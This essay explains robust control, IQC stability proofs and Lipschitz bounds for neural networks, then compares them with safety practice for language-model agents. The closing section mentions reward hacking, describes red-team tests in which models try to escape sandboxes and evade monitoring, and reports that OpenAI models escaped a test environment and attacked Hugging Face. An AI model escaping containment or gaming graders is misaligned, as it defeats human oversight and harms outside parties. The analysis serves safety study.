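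A signal that circulates without outside input would have to satisfy both Δ and G. Δ makes the integral non-negative and G makes it negative, so the only such signal is zero. The proof starts at τ = 0, where the loop is open and therefore stable, and shows that the loop cannot lose stability as τ increases to 1. *A Dissipation Inequality Formulation for Stability Analysis with Integral Quadratic Constraints*, by Seiler, Packard and Balas, points out that this argument bounds the signals over every finite period, although the constraints it uses need hold only over infinite time.

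The third condition must hold at infinitely many frequencies. *On dynamic dissipation inequalities for stability analysis* (2018) explains that the Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma converts it into a single matrix inequality, which a computer can check.

### From a sector to a matrix inequality

Suppose the component is a function w = f(v) whose graph lies between the lines αv and βv. Engineers call this region a sector, and the function satisfies

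(w − αv)(βv − w) ≥ 0

at every moment. Lur'e and Postnikov asked in 1944 which linear systems stay stable with every such function in the loop, according to LTH's *Absolute stability, dissipativity and IQCs* (2017).

Let the linear part be dx/dt = Ax + Bw with v = Cx. Look for a positive definite matrix P and a number λ ≥ 0 such that V = xᵀPx satisfies

dV/dt + 2λ(w − αv)(βv − w) < 0

for every x and w that are not both zero. The second term is never negative for the real component, so V must fall. Since the left side is quadratic in x and w, the condition is the matrix inequality

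[ AᵀP + PA − 2αβλCᵀC , PB + (α + β)λCᵀ ; BᵀP + (α + β)λC , −2λ ] < 0,

where the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks. The unknowns P and λ enter linearly, so a semidefinite program can find them, and together they form a certificate.

For the mass on a spring with damping 0.1, this test certifies stiffness errors only up to about 0.1, the same limit as the mu test without G. The sector inequality holds separately at each moment, so the proof also has to cover a stiffness that changes with time. If the spring is stiffer whenever the mass moves towards the centre and softer whenever it moves away, the mass gains energy on each swing. This gain exceeds the energy lost to damping once the stiffness varies by about 0.16 in each direction. The test is somewhat conservative for a changing stiffness and very conservative for a constant one. A less conservative test needs an added constraint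 that links different moments.

### Gradient descent as a feedback loop

Lessard, Recht and Packard (2014), in *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, applied the method to algorithms that minimise a function f. Gradient descent repeats the step

x⁺ = x − α∇f(x),

where α is now the step size. This is a linear system, which remembers x and subtracts a multiple of its input, in feedback with the gradient ∇f. The algorithm's designer doesn't know f, but may know that its curvature lies between m and L everywhere. The ratio κ = L/m measures how hard the problem is.

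Let e be the distance from x to the minimum and g the gradient at x. The bounds on curvature put the gradient in a sector:

(g − me)ᵀ(Le − g) ≥ 0.

For the step size α = 2/(L + m), expanding the square of e⁺ = e − αg gives

|e⁺|² = ((κ − 1)/(κ + 1))² |e|² − α²(g − me)ᵀ(Le − g).

The last term can only reduce the error, so each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by at most (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), which is 0.923 for κ = 25. This bound cannot be improved, because a quadratic function with curvature L everywhere attains it.

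This rate was already known, but the IQC proof needs weaker assumptions than the usual proofs. It uses only the sector inequality at each step, so the rate holds even if an adversary replaces f with another function of the same class after every step, as long as the minimum stays in place. For algorithms with memory, a computer searches for P and the weights. A typical search has a few unknowns, regardless of how many variables f has or how many steps the algorithm takes, and runs in under 10 milliseconds on a laptop.

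The same analysis shows that the fastest step size is sensitive to gradient errors. If the computed gradient is 1 percent too large, a step where the curvature is L multiplies the error in the iterate by 1 − 2.02κ/(κ + 1). This factor is below −1 once κ exceeds 100, and the iterates diverge. With the smaller step 1/L, gradient descent converges despite gradient errors of this kind up to 100 percent, but it converges more slowly when the gradient is exact, with a factor of 1 − 1/κ instead of (κ − 1)/(κ + 1).

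### A heavy-ball method that never converges

Boris Polyak's heavy-ball method adds momentum to gradient descent:

x⁺ = x − α∇f(x) + β(x − x₋),

where x₋ is the previous point. For quadratic functions with curvature between 1 and 25, the best settings are α = 1/9 and β = 4/9, and the error then shrinks by a factor of 2/3 per step in the long run. Nesterov's accelerated method also uses momentum but evaluates the gradient at a point further along. The table compares the long-run factors for κ = 25:

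| Method | Quadratic functions | Every function with curvature from 1 to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, step 2/(L + m) | 0.923 | 0.923 |
| Nesterov's method, standard settings | 0.80 | 0.894 or better |
| Heavy ball, best settings for quadratics | 0.667 | no guarantee |

Lessard and colleagues tried to certify the heavy-ball method for all these functions. With the sector inequality alone, they found a certificate only for κ up to about 6. They then added a constraint linking the gradients at consecutive steps, which holds only if both come from the same function, and this raised the limit to about 18.

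A missing certificate implies only that some sequence of points satisfies all the constraints without converging, and possibly no single function f produces that sequence. The result suggested looking for a counterexample above 18, and they found one at κ = 25, a function of one variable with gradient

25x for x below 1,
x + 24 for x from 1 to 2,
25x − 24 for x above 2.

The minimum is at 0. Starting from rest at 3.3, the method goes to −3.2, 2.8 and 0.36, then settles into a cycle through −1.80, 2.12 and 0.65. All three points lie where the curvature is 25, but at 2.12 the gradient also has an offset of 24, which adds 24/9 to the next iterate and sustains the oscillation. The cycle attracts nearby trajectories, so small rounding errors do not break it.

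In both this example and Doyle's LQG example, a design that is optimal for its assumed model can fail when the real system differs from that model.

The same error appeared earlier in control theory, when Rudolf Kalman conjectured in 1957 that a loop that is stable for every constant gain in a range is also stable for any nonlinear component whose slope stays in that range. The conjecture is false, as LTH notes, and the heavy-ball cycle is a simple counterexample for discrete-time loops.

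The constraint on consecutive gradients matters for Nesterov's method too. With the sector inequality alone, Lessard and colleagues could certify the method only up to κ of about 11.7. With both constraints, they obtained a rate slightly better than the one Nesterov had proved. They also searched a three-parameter family of algorithms that includes all the methods in the table, and found settings that trade speed for tolerance of gradient errors. The search is limited to small families because they checked the settings one by one on a grid.

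### Bounding a network's Lipschitz constant

A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest change in its output per unit of change in its input. The simplest upper bound is the product of the norms of the layers' weight matrices. It is quick to compute but can be very loose.

IQCs tighten bounds on a neural network's Lipschitz constant because an activation function resembles the gradient of a convex function. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) attributes this interpretation to LipSDP, the semidefinite method of Fazlyab and colleagues. ReLU, for instance, is the gradient of half its own square, a function whose curvature is 0 or 1. If a unit's input changes by d and its output by w, then w(d − w) ≥ 0, which is the sector inequality with limits 0 and 1. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) combines one such inequality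 per unit into a semidefinite program that minimises the bound.

Take the network relu(x) − relu(x), whose output is always 0. The first layer copies x to two units and the second subtracts one from the other. Each layer has norm √2, so the product bound is 2. For LipSDP, let w₁ and w₂ be the changes in the two units' outputs when x changes by d. Then

d² − (w₁ − w₂)² = (d − w₁ − w₂)² + 2w₁(d − w₁) + 2w₂(d − w₂).

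No term on the right can be negative, so the output changes by at most |d|. This gives a bound of 1, although the true constant is 0.

LipSDP misses the true value because it uses only the weights. The network relu(x) − relu(x − 1) has the same weights and differs only in one bias, the constant added to a unit's input. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. A method that does not use the biases must give both networks the same bound, which therefore cannot be below 1.

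The original LipSDP also allowed inequalities that link pairs of units. These give a Lipschitz bound of 0 for relu(x) − relu(x), which is correct, but also for relu(x) − relu(x − 1), which is wrong. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) mentions published counterexamples and uses one separate inequality per unit, as in the calculation above. The semidefinite program was solved correctly, but the certificate was wrong because one of the assumed inequalities was false, and other certificates can fail in the same way.

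In deep networks the product bound can exceed the true Lipschitz constant by orders of magnitude. The network relu(x) + relu(−x) computes |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. LipSDP gives 1, but the product bound is 2. Stacking ten of these networks still computes |x|, and LipSDP still gives 1, but the product bound grows to 1,024.

### Scaling up to deep networks

LipSDP's constraint matrix has a row for every unit in the network, so the semidefinite program is slow to solve for large networks. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is also impractical because it is NP-hard. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) splits the large constraint into an equivalent set of smaller ones, using the fact that each layer interacts only with its neighbours. The resulting bound is the same as LipSDP's, and the speed advantage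 grows with network depth.

Newer methods go through the network layer by layer. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, compare several of them:

- ECLipsE solves one small semidefinite program per layer, so its running time grows in proportion to depth and its memory use does not grow with depth. In tests its bounds were nearly as tight as LipSDP's.
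- ECLipsE-Fast replaces each program with a formula. It is almost insensitive to depth but gives looser bounds. For relu(x) − relu(x), the formula gives √2, or about 1.41, between the product bound and LipSDP's.
- EP-LipSDP rewrites the whole problem so that a simpler optimiser can solve it with much less memory, and it keeps LipSDP's optimal bound.

None of these removes the trade-off between tightness and computation. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) described methods based on LipSDP as still much less scalable than the product of norms. The comparisons of tightness are also empirical. An engineer can measure how much looser a fast method's bound is than LipSDP's only on networks small enough for LipSDP, and LipSDP's own bound may be loose.

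### Neural networks as controllers

A network can also act as the controller in a feedback loop. One way to prove the loop stable is to compute a Lipschitz bound for the network and apply the small-gain theorem. This cannot work if the plant is unstable on its own, because a network that always outputs 0 satisfies any Lipschitz bound and would leave the plant unstable.

Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, avoid this problem by using sector limits that hold only in a limited region. For example, the one-state plant dx/dt = x + u can be controlled by a single unit, u = −4 tanh(x). Over all x, the ratio tanh(x)/x takes every value between 0 and 1, and a ratio near 0 means almost no feedback. For |x| up to 3, the ratio stays between 0.33 and 1, so the feedback gain is between 1.33 and 4, above the gain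 of 1 that the plant needs. So x² falls, and any state that starts in this range returns to zero.

Widening the range lowers the smallest possible gain, which drops to 1 at |x| of about 4.0. Beyond that point the controller is actually too weak, so in this case the method finds the whole region of attraction (the set of starting states from which the loop recovers). If the actuator might deliver 20 percent less than commanded, the certified region shrinks to |x| below about 3.2.

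With more states, the certified region is an ellipsoid, the set where xᵀPx is at most 1. It has to fit inside the region where the sector limits hold, and a semidefinite program searches for a suitable P. Yin and colleagues' first theorem covers linear plants. Their second adds IQCs for unmodelled dynamics, delays and other nonlinearities, and allows a constraint linking the activations at consecutive steps, like the one that helped with the optimisation algorithms. They applied the theorems to networks trained to balance an inverted pendulum, a nonlinear plant, and to steer a vehicle with an uncertain actuator. The ellipsoid lies inside the true region of attraction, so a state outside it may still return to equilibrium. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) uses local constraints of this kind to design controllers as well, again with some conservatism.

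Size is an obstacle here too. In a test that retains every layer, the matrix grows with the total number of units. Wang and colleagues reduce it by computing a certificate for all layers but the last with one of the fast Lipschitz methods. They then combine that certificate with the last layer and the plant in a smaller matrix inequality. If m is the number of states, uncertain signals and disturbances outside the network, the sizes compare as follows. The example has 50 layers of 256 units and m = 20:

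| Test | Rows in the matrix | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| All layers kept | m + all units | 12,820 |
| Wang and colleagues' reduced test | m + units in the last two layers | 532 |
| Small gain | m + units in the last layer | 276 |

The small-gain test reduces the network to one number, while the reduced test keeps some information about which directions in the state the network responds to. The reduced test tightens its result by updating different parts of the certificate in turn.

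Wang and colleagues compare pairs of trajectories because a network with biases may shift the loop's equilibrium to an unknown point. Their certificate proves that any two trajectories approach each other when there is no disturbance, and it bounds how far two different disturbances can drive the outputs apart. It doesn't always prove that the trajectories settle at a point, and Wang and colleagues give a counterexample.

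They report the tightest upper bounds on gain so far for loops with large networks, but comparing these with other upper bounds does not show how far they lie above the true gain. Their constraints hold for all inputs and allow every unit to have a slope of 0, so the test can succeed only if the plant is stable without the network, for instance because a conventional controller stabilises it. If the network must stabilise the plant by itself, an engineer still needs local limits like those of Yin and colleagues.

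### Networks with the bound built in

A designer can also choose an architecture in which a Lipschitz bound holds for every value of the weights, instead of computing one after training. The easiest way is to divide each weight matrix by its norm, so that no layer can amplify a change in its input. This restricts what the network can represent. For example, the two-layer network for |x| has layers of norm √2, and after the division it computes |x|/2, even though |x| already has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

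The analysis of gradient descent suggests a better layer:

x⁺ = x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀ relu(Wx + b).

The layer is a gradient step on a convex function whose curvature lies between 0 and L = ‖W‖², with step size 2/L. The sector inequality also holds for the difference between two points, so the step never moves them further apart. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1 for every nonzero W and every b. With W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2relu(x) = −|x|, so it can represent the function that normalisation halves. Training can adjust W and b freely, without solving a semidefinite program.

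Other designs build in more general semidefinite conditions. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls semidefinite programming a leading efficient way to train networks under a Lipschitz limit and to verify trained ones.

### Properties a Lipschitz bound does not cover

A Lipschitz bound limits how much a change in the input can change the output, but it does not guarantee that the output is correct. A classifier that gives every image the same scores has a Lipschitz constant of 0, yet it cannot tell one image from another.

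For an ordinary classifier, the bound is useful only together with the margin between the top two scores. If the vector of scores has Lipschitz constant L, the difference between two scores changes by at most √2·L times the size of the input change. Changing each of the 150,528 inputs of a typical image network by 1/255 produces a change of Euclidean size 1.52. A network with L = 1 therefore needs a margin of 2.15 to guarantee the same answer, and one with L = 100 needs 215.

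Distance between inputs is also a poor measure of similarity in meaning. Shifting an image sideways by a few pixels can be a very large change by this measure, even though a person would hardly notice, so the guarantee usually doesn't cover such shifts.

A global bound applies to all inputs, including ones that never occur, so a single steep region anywhere can make it large. Local bounds avoid this problem but must be recomputed for each new input. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* notes that algorithms can compute the local constant efficiently to any accuracy when the region is small enough, but that bound propagation becomes uninformative when the region is large. Any certificate computed after training, global or local, applies only to the weights at that point, so further training invalidates it.

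## What worst-case design cost in performance, effort and adoption

Worst-case design has four main drawbacks. The controller performs less well on the plant the designer expected. The uncertainty set may be too large, which adds conservatism. The computed controller may be too large to install or too opaque to explain. Someone also has to specify the uncertainty set and the weights. The table gives one figure from each of several cases, all but the last from earlier sections.

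| Case | Type of cost | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Doyle's two-state plant | performance | on the exact model, a hand-tuned controller with wide margins costs about 3,000 times as much as LQG |
| Plant with one state, θ = 0.25 | performance | average cost rises by 5 percent |
| Distillation column | performance | error measure without valve errors rises from 0.50 to 0.79 |
| Tube example | performance | the plan loses a fifth of the state and input ranges |
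| Mass on a spring | set too large | the test without G certifies a tenth of the stiffness error that the mass tolerates |
| NASA's five-channel process | complexity | 80 controller states for a process model with none |
| Eurostar satellite | labour | more than 1,000 plant models to prepare |

The figures are in different units, so they can't be used to rank the cases. The factor of 3,000 also overstates the penalty for robustness, because it comes from sensor noise that a slower filter would reduce, with some loss of margin.

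Some loss of performance is unavoidable with any method. Ganet-Schoeller, Desmariaux and Combier (2017), in *Structured Control for Future European Launchers*, write that "an ill-known system cannot be controlled in a highly efficient way". The other three drawbacks depend on the tools, and engineers have reduced them by changing tools.

### The GARTEUR design challenge and its sequel

From 1994 to 1997 the Group for Aeronautical Research and Technology in Europe (GARTEUR) ran a design challenge for robust flight control. Industry mostly used classical frequency-response methods, and the organisers wanted to narrow the gap between theory and practice. *Robust flight control: A design challenge* (Magni, Bennani and Terlouw, 1997) collects the results.

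The challenge had two benchmark problems, landing a large cargo aircraft automatically and flying a military aircraft at high angles of attack. The organisers presented twelve methods, including H-infinity control, mu-synthesis, linear-quadratic control, predictive control and fuzzy logic. The book contains twelve designs for the cargo aircraft, one of them classical, and six for the military aircraft. Two of the designs for each aircraft use mu-synthesis. Teams from the aircraft industry then evaluated the designs.

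GARTEUR's follow-up project, from 1999 to 2002, asked industry to judge individual methods for clearance, the step in which a manufacturer proves to the authorities that a flight controller is safe before flight tests. Engineers normally check a grid of flight conditions and combinations of parameter errors. The project tried five alternatives to this on the earlier military aircraft, fitted with a controller from the design challenge. *New Analysis Techniques for Clearance of Flight Control Laws* (Selier, Fielding and colleagues, 2004) reports 21 evaluations by ten flight control specialists from industry, covering the methods' generality, conservatism, reliability and effort.

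| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mu-analysis | clears whole regions of parameter values in one test | conservative, and cannot readily handle nonlinear criteria |
| ν-gap (a measure of how much two plants differ under feedback) | shows which parameters matter at each frequency | covers only the stability margin, and needs advanced mathematics |
| Polynomial-based test | suits close study of areas near a limit | linear criteria only, and relatively slow to compute |
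| Bifurcation analysis | links results to the physics | may miss the worst case |
| Optimisation search | handles almost any criterion | may miss the worst case |

The specialists considered the optimisation search the most promising, although failing to find a failure does not prove that none exists. They valued its generality because clearance includes nonlinear questions, such as whether a hard pull on the stick takes the aircraft past its angle-of-attack limit. They thought mu-analysis was better suited to the end of design or the start of clearance, and said that making it less conservative was "essential" before engineers could use it for clearance itself. An overcautious bound can lead to unnecessary flight restrictions or extra analysis.

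Building the uncertainty model for mu took a large share of the effort because the analysts had to extract it from a nonlinear simulation. The ratings are expert opinions rather than measured hours, and Selier and colleagues stress that the methods were still developing. The ratings are useful evidence nonetheless, because the specialists compared the methods on a shared problem.

### Adoption in industry

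In 2017 Tariq Samad published a survey of an industry committee of the International Federation of Automatic Control. All 23 respondents rated PID control, which acts on the error, its accumulated total and its rate of change, as having high impact. Model predictive control received that rating from 78 percent and robust control from 13 percent (three people). The sample is small, and the survey measures committee members' opinions rather than installed controllers. It also understates the influence of robustness ideas, since an engineer who tunes a PID loop to a 6 dB margin would probably count the result as PID control.

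Adoption is easier to document in spaceflight. Ganet-Schoeller and colleagues, who work in the European launcher industry, report that Ariane 5 used H-infinity control after a test flight in 2001, with better performance and lower development cost. They also mention LQG control on Ariane 5, so H-infinity probably replaced another optimal method rather than hand tuning. The standard H-infinity procedure gives a controller with as many states as the plant model and its weights combined, so the Ariane designers limited their design choices to avoid having to simplify the controller afterwards.

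The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) describes communications satellites whose large solar arrays turn once a day relative to the satellite's body and vibrate with very little damping. During orbit corrections, the controller must keep the pointing error below 0.1 degrees while the vibration frequencies shift.

Falcoz, Pittet and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic design methods of robust and structured controllers for satellites*, list H-infinity designs in Airbus programmes from 1998 onwards, including the orbit controllers of Mars Express in 2003 and Rosetta in 2004. Yet the method had not entered daily production, for four reasons:

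- Large plant models led to controllers too large to install.
- Engineers found it hard to shrink a controller without losing performance.
- Non-specialists struggled to choose the weights.
- The methods were hard to use when results were due quickly.

Engineers often preferred a brute-force search over tuning parameters. For the Eurostar satellite, the Airbus procedure generates more than 1,000 plant models from different array positions and worst-case parameter combinations. Using such a list is one way to avoid oversized uncertainty sets because, unlike the discs of H-infinity design, it contains only plants that the physical model can produce. But a finite list provides no guarantee for plants between its entries.

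### Fixing the controller's structure before optimising

Fixed-structure H-infinity design addresses the complexity. The engineer first chooses a controller of a familiar form, such as a PID law followed by a filter, and leaves some numbers x free. The software then looks for the x that minimises

max over k of ‖Tₖ(x)‖∞,

where Tₖ is the weighted response that expresses requirement k, computed on whichever plant model that requirement concerns.

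This form also removes a source of conservatism. Standard H-infinity design minimises the norm of one matrix that contains every response, including some that have no requirement on them. For example, if two responses must each stay within 1, and both they and their two cross-terms equal 1, the matrix has norm 2. The design then fails a limit of 1 on the matrix even though it meets both requirements. The fixed-structure method leaves the cross-terms out.

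The optimisation is harder, however. Suppose that raising a gain k reduces the effect of wind, which is 1/k, but increases a bending vibration, which is k/4. The larger of the two is smallest at k = 2, where both equal 0.5. At that point the slope of the larger value jumps from −0.25 to 0.25, so an ordinary gradient method can keep stepping back and forth across the corner. Researchers developed special algorithms for such corners. As with D-K iteration, the software may find only a local optimum, so a different starting point may give a different controller. Seiler dates the two MATLAB tools, hinfstruct and systune, to 2010 and 2014.

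Ganet-Schoeller and colleagues tested systune on a simulated rocket with more than 20 uncertain parameters, using three payloads and four wind profiles. They compared its fixed-structure controller with a standard H-infinity controller that already met every requirement. The fixed-structure controller reduced aerodynamic loads by 5 to 15 percent and total nozzle movement by about 60 percent. Both designs used H-infinity methods, so the difference reflects performance lost to the older tool rather than to robustness. Ganet-Schoeller and colleagues acknowledge that the standard controller left a small margin for improvement.

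The rocket's mass and aerodynamics change throughout the ascent, so one fixed controller would have to tolerate the full range of conditions. Gain scheduling avoids this by changing the controller during flight. Ganet-Schoeller and colleagues designed the first controller for the moment of greatest aerodynamic pressure, then worked forwards and backwards in time. They started each optimisation from the neighbouring controller and limited how the filters could vary, which kept the local optimiser from producing abrupt changes. In flight, they interpolated between the resulting controllers. But each H-infinity bound applies to a plant frozen at one instant, so they relied on simulations of the whole ascent to cover the times in between.

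Keeping a familiar controller structure helps with certification. *Design and Simulator Evaluation of a Structured 2DoF H∞ Loop-Shaping Control Law* (Marques, Stroosma and Theodoulis, 2025) applies structured H∞ loop shaping to a business jet because the method lets designers reuse controller structures that certification procedures require. Gain scheduling has a long record in commercial aviation, but Dionne (2022) calls it "time-consuming and costly" and uses fixed-structure optimisation to shorten the work.

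### Retuning Rosetta in 2014

Rosetta, the European Space Agency's comet probe, is the best-known use of these tools in flight. *How We Saved the Rosetta Mission*, by Apkarian, Noll and Falcoz, describes the case and reprints part of the Airbus account. During a manoeuvre before the probe began hibernating in June 2011, it unexpectedly turned away from its intended direction and entered safe mode. Engineers traced the problem to thruster 9, which had lost 7.4 percent of its efficiency.

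Thruster 9 is one of four that push in the same direction to change the probe's speed. At the original thrust of 10 newtons, the loss is 0.74 newtons, acting 1.16 metres to one side of the centre line. If all four fire together, the imbalance produces a torque of roughly 0.86 newton-metres around the axis on which the probe drifted, and the original controller could not compensate for it.

The Airbus engineers revised the set to assume that thrust had fallen to 0.7 × (1 − 0.074), or about 65 percent, of its original value, and that each thruster might point up to 0.4 degrees off its nominal direction. They designed new controllers with hinfstruct in March 2014, after the probe came out of hibernation, and operators uploaded them in May, before the manoeuvres that brought it to the comet. Apkarian and colleagues say that the on-board computer accepted controllers of order 8 at most, but the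 reprinted account describes five second-order filters per axis, which would give a total order of 10, so the exact limit is unclear.

The controller replaced on Rosetta was itself an H-infinity design, according to Falcoz and colleagues. A newer tool with an updated uncertainty set therefore replaced an older worst-case design, not a classical one.

Apkarian and Noll invented the algorithm behind hinfstruct, so their claim that it saved the mission needs some caution. They write that Airbus and the French space agency CNES had failed with their own software, but the delay alone is not evidence of this, because the probe was in hibernation for 31 of the months between the fault and the fix. In Airbus's regular process, hinfstruct supplies a good first guess, which an older in-house tool still refines to meet nonlinear constraints. *Structured H∞ and LPV Control Design for the VEGA Launch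 Vehicle* (Navarro-Tapia, Marcos and colleagues, 2017) lists other flown uses, including the French Microscope satellite and piloted flight tests.

### Sampling the set

Another way to reduce effort is to accept a probabilistic guarantee. If each of 20 parameters can be at either end of its range, there are 1,048,576 combinations to test. Instead, an engineer can test plants drawn at random from the set. If at least a fraction ε of the plants fail, the chance that N independent draws all pass is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. With ε = 1 percent, if all 688 draws pass, the engineer can be 99.9 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of plants fail, however many parameters there are.

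The calculation requires a probability distribution over the plants and samples that were not used for tuning. Unlike a worst-case proof, it cannot rule out a rare but disastrous combination.

Designers can also train on random plants, as in domain randomisation. Seiler describes reinforcement-learning experiments on Doyle's two-state example. With enough data, the learning algorithm converges to the LQG controller, which has poor margins. The remedy is to multiply the actuator's gain by a random number between 1 − b and 1 + b during training.

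With b = 0.1 and the weights q = σ = 60, the original LQG controller would be unstable for about 60 percent of the randomly drawn plants. The cost of an unstable loop grows without limit as the run gets longer, so even an average over random plants pushes the algorithm towards a controller that stabilises nearly all of them. *Machine Learning 4 Controls* (Bennani, Girouart and Casasco, 2020) shows the same trade-off as worst-case design. As b increases, robustness rises and performance falls, and the designer still has to choose b.

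### Testing and engineering judgement

The opposing view is that much of a real machine's robustness comes from testing and experience rather than proof. Selier and colleagues say that manufacturers could already clear flight controllers. Engineers analyse a controller on the desktop, let pilots fly it in a simulator, test it with real hardware on the ground and clear it formally before the first flight. The stability boundaries they apply come from experience, as the 6 dB rule does. A small violation need not restrict the aircraft if engineers investigate further and find it harmless. New methods were attractive mainly because they might reduce the effort or make the results more reliable.

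This process can miss dangerous cases because the grid may omit the worst combination of parameters and flight conditions. Simulation also cannot reveal effects that the simulator leaves out. Seiler calls these "unknown unknowns" and notes that even detailed models have them, which is a reason to include unmodelled dynamics in the uncertainty set. Flight tests like those of the X-29 can expose such effects, but only under the conditions flown.

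Proofs have also become easier to compute. In one of Seiler's examples, it took 102 seconds to bound the final position of a two-link robot arm under every allowed disturbance and model error. Engineers still need to know the machine to choose how much disturbance and error to allow. Doyle (2014), in *40 years of robust control*, wrote that mu and H-infinity had seemed like a panacea at the time but were not. Rosetta's first H-infinity controller did not protect the probe from a weakened thruster, and engineers had to diagnose the fault before any software could design for it.

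## Plant uncertainty compared with uncertainty about learned AI systems

A worst-case guarantee needs a nominal model, an uncertainty set, a specification of what must hold and a certificate proving that it holds. Tests then check whether the assumptions fit the real system. Aircraft engineers have all of these. Developers of language-model agents, which carry out long tasks by running software and using the internet, have little besides tests, and their tests have a weakness that aircraft tests do not.

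### Four systems side by side

The first three columns of the table describe the X-29's pitch loop, the one-unit controller u = −4 tanh(x) with a possibly weak actuator, and the image networks of the 2026 verification competition, all from earlier sections. The last column describes practice at OpenAI. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, gives initial guidelines for documenting safety before a training run may continue. A Chinese-language news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* by 卜淑情, summarises them in more detail, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's procedures in November.

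| | Aircraft loop | Small neural controller | Image classifier, bounded pixel changes | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | linear equations for each flight condition | dx/dt = x + u | the network's own weights, known exactly | weights known exactly, but no equations for the people and systems it acts on |
| Uncertainty set | gain off by ±6 dB or phase by ±45°, one path at a time | actuator up to 20 percent weak | each pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range | unwritten; monitors look for known types of misbehaviour |
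| Specification | the loop stays stable | the state returns to zero from any start between −3.2 and 3.2 | the top-scoring label stays the same | graders for training tasks, and rules such as no live internet access in training; incomplete |
| Certificate | margins calculated from the model | x², which falls along every trajectory | bounds on the scores, which outsiders usually cannot check | none; senior staff review a written argument |
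| Test | frequency sweeps in flight | simulated runs from many starting states | gradient search for an image that changes the label | attacks on the sandbox, monitoring, and evaluations that the agent may recognise |

Engineers know an aircraft's dynamics only approximately, whereas OpenAI knows its agent's weights exactly, and those weights determine how the model responds to a given text. But whether a response does harm depends on the people, companies and machines it reaches, and nobody has equations that describe how they will behave.

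The classifier's specification is already weaker than the aircraft's, because stability is close to what a flight control engineer wants, while a classifier can keep the same label and still be wrong. Network size is a separate problem. Verification tools have proved properties of an image network with 138 million parameters, but only because someone had defined the allowed images and the property to prove. A faster tool would not help with the agent, because there is no defined set for it to search.

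### Lessons that carry over

Doyle's LQG controller had almost no stability margin, and the optimisation did not reveal this because the cost function had no term for model error. Reinforcement learning raises a language model's average score from a set of graders, and properties the graders don't measure can likewise deteriorate unnoticed. One known result is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader. According to 卜, the September guidelines call for agents that find and repair faulty training environments. *At least it's an ethos?* warns that an engineer whose only goal is to minimise cost gets "cheap, fragile garbage". Developers can follow Doyle's advice to LQG designers and test each finished model for properties that its training score leaves out.

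Designers also have to write the uncertainty set down. In the tube example, the first push above the assumed limit proved the written figure wrong. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the similar example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without help. The car has a low failure rate among the drivers it met, but that rate may no longer hold if people later drive more aggressively around such cars. A developer who has recorded the assumption about other drivers can watch for that change. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* recounts how OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environment in July 2026 and attacked the startup Hugging Face. No uncertainty set written in advance included that conduct.

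Knowing how errors are structured can make a guarantee much less cautious, but only if the errors really have that structure. One controller for the distillation column met its target when the two valves' errors were independent and missed it when each valve's error also affected the other flow. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same gain for redundant safeguards. If two safeguards fail independently, each once in 100 cases, they fail together once in 10,000. If half of each one's failures instead have a cause that makes both fail, they fail together at least once in 200 cases.

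OpenAI organises its protections in four layers so that safety doesn't depend on any single one. The benefit depends on how independently the layers fail, which the company would have to determine by experiment. In *Reticulating Splines*, Recht (2026) uses the structured singular value to give a similar warning that an engineer who considers only independent errors may conclude that an unstable system is stable.

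Engineers can calculate some limits of a control system before building it. The X-29's designers could have used Bode's integral to work out how good their control loop could be before the argument began over whose design was at fault. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent is statistical. Dalrymple and colleagues write that after a million miles without intervention, a self-driving car's failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The evidence for this is weak, since a car with exactly that rate would have a clean record 37 percent of the time. Reaching 95 percent confidence takes about three million miles without intervention. By the same calculation, a team limited to 10,000 test runs knows in advance that, even if the agent never fails, it can only claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about three in 10,000. This limits what the team can prove about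 the agent, whereas Bode's integral limits what any controller can do.

Engineers bound mu from both sides, with a proof of safety and a search for a dangerous error. Developers of agents have only the search. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet from inside the sandbox, escape its security boundaries, or contact agents they should be isolated from. A successful escape proves that a flaw exists, but a failed attempt doesn't show that a better attacker would fail. The wrong results in the 2026 verification competition showed that a claimed proof also needs an independent search. The September guidelines include a human version of this check, in which a second team member looks for flaws in the safety argument and writes a dissenting report that the training team has to answer.

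### Where the comparison breaks down

The X-29's models predicted its margins to within 1.5 dB and 3 degrees, and nobody can predict an AI agent's conduct with comparable accuracy. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for log-perplexity, the average penalty a model incurs when it predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) puts GPT-4 at about 0.91. Pachocki wrote that transformative capabilities emerged in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics once log-perplexity fell below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 began to resolve open mathematical problems. OpenAI expects more such capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70. These figures help the company guess when capabilities will jump, but they do not predict what an agent will do with them, and Pachocki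 concedes that perplexity does not map directly onto tasks.

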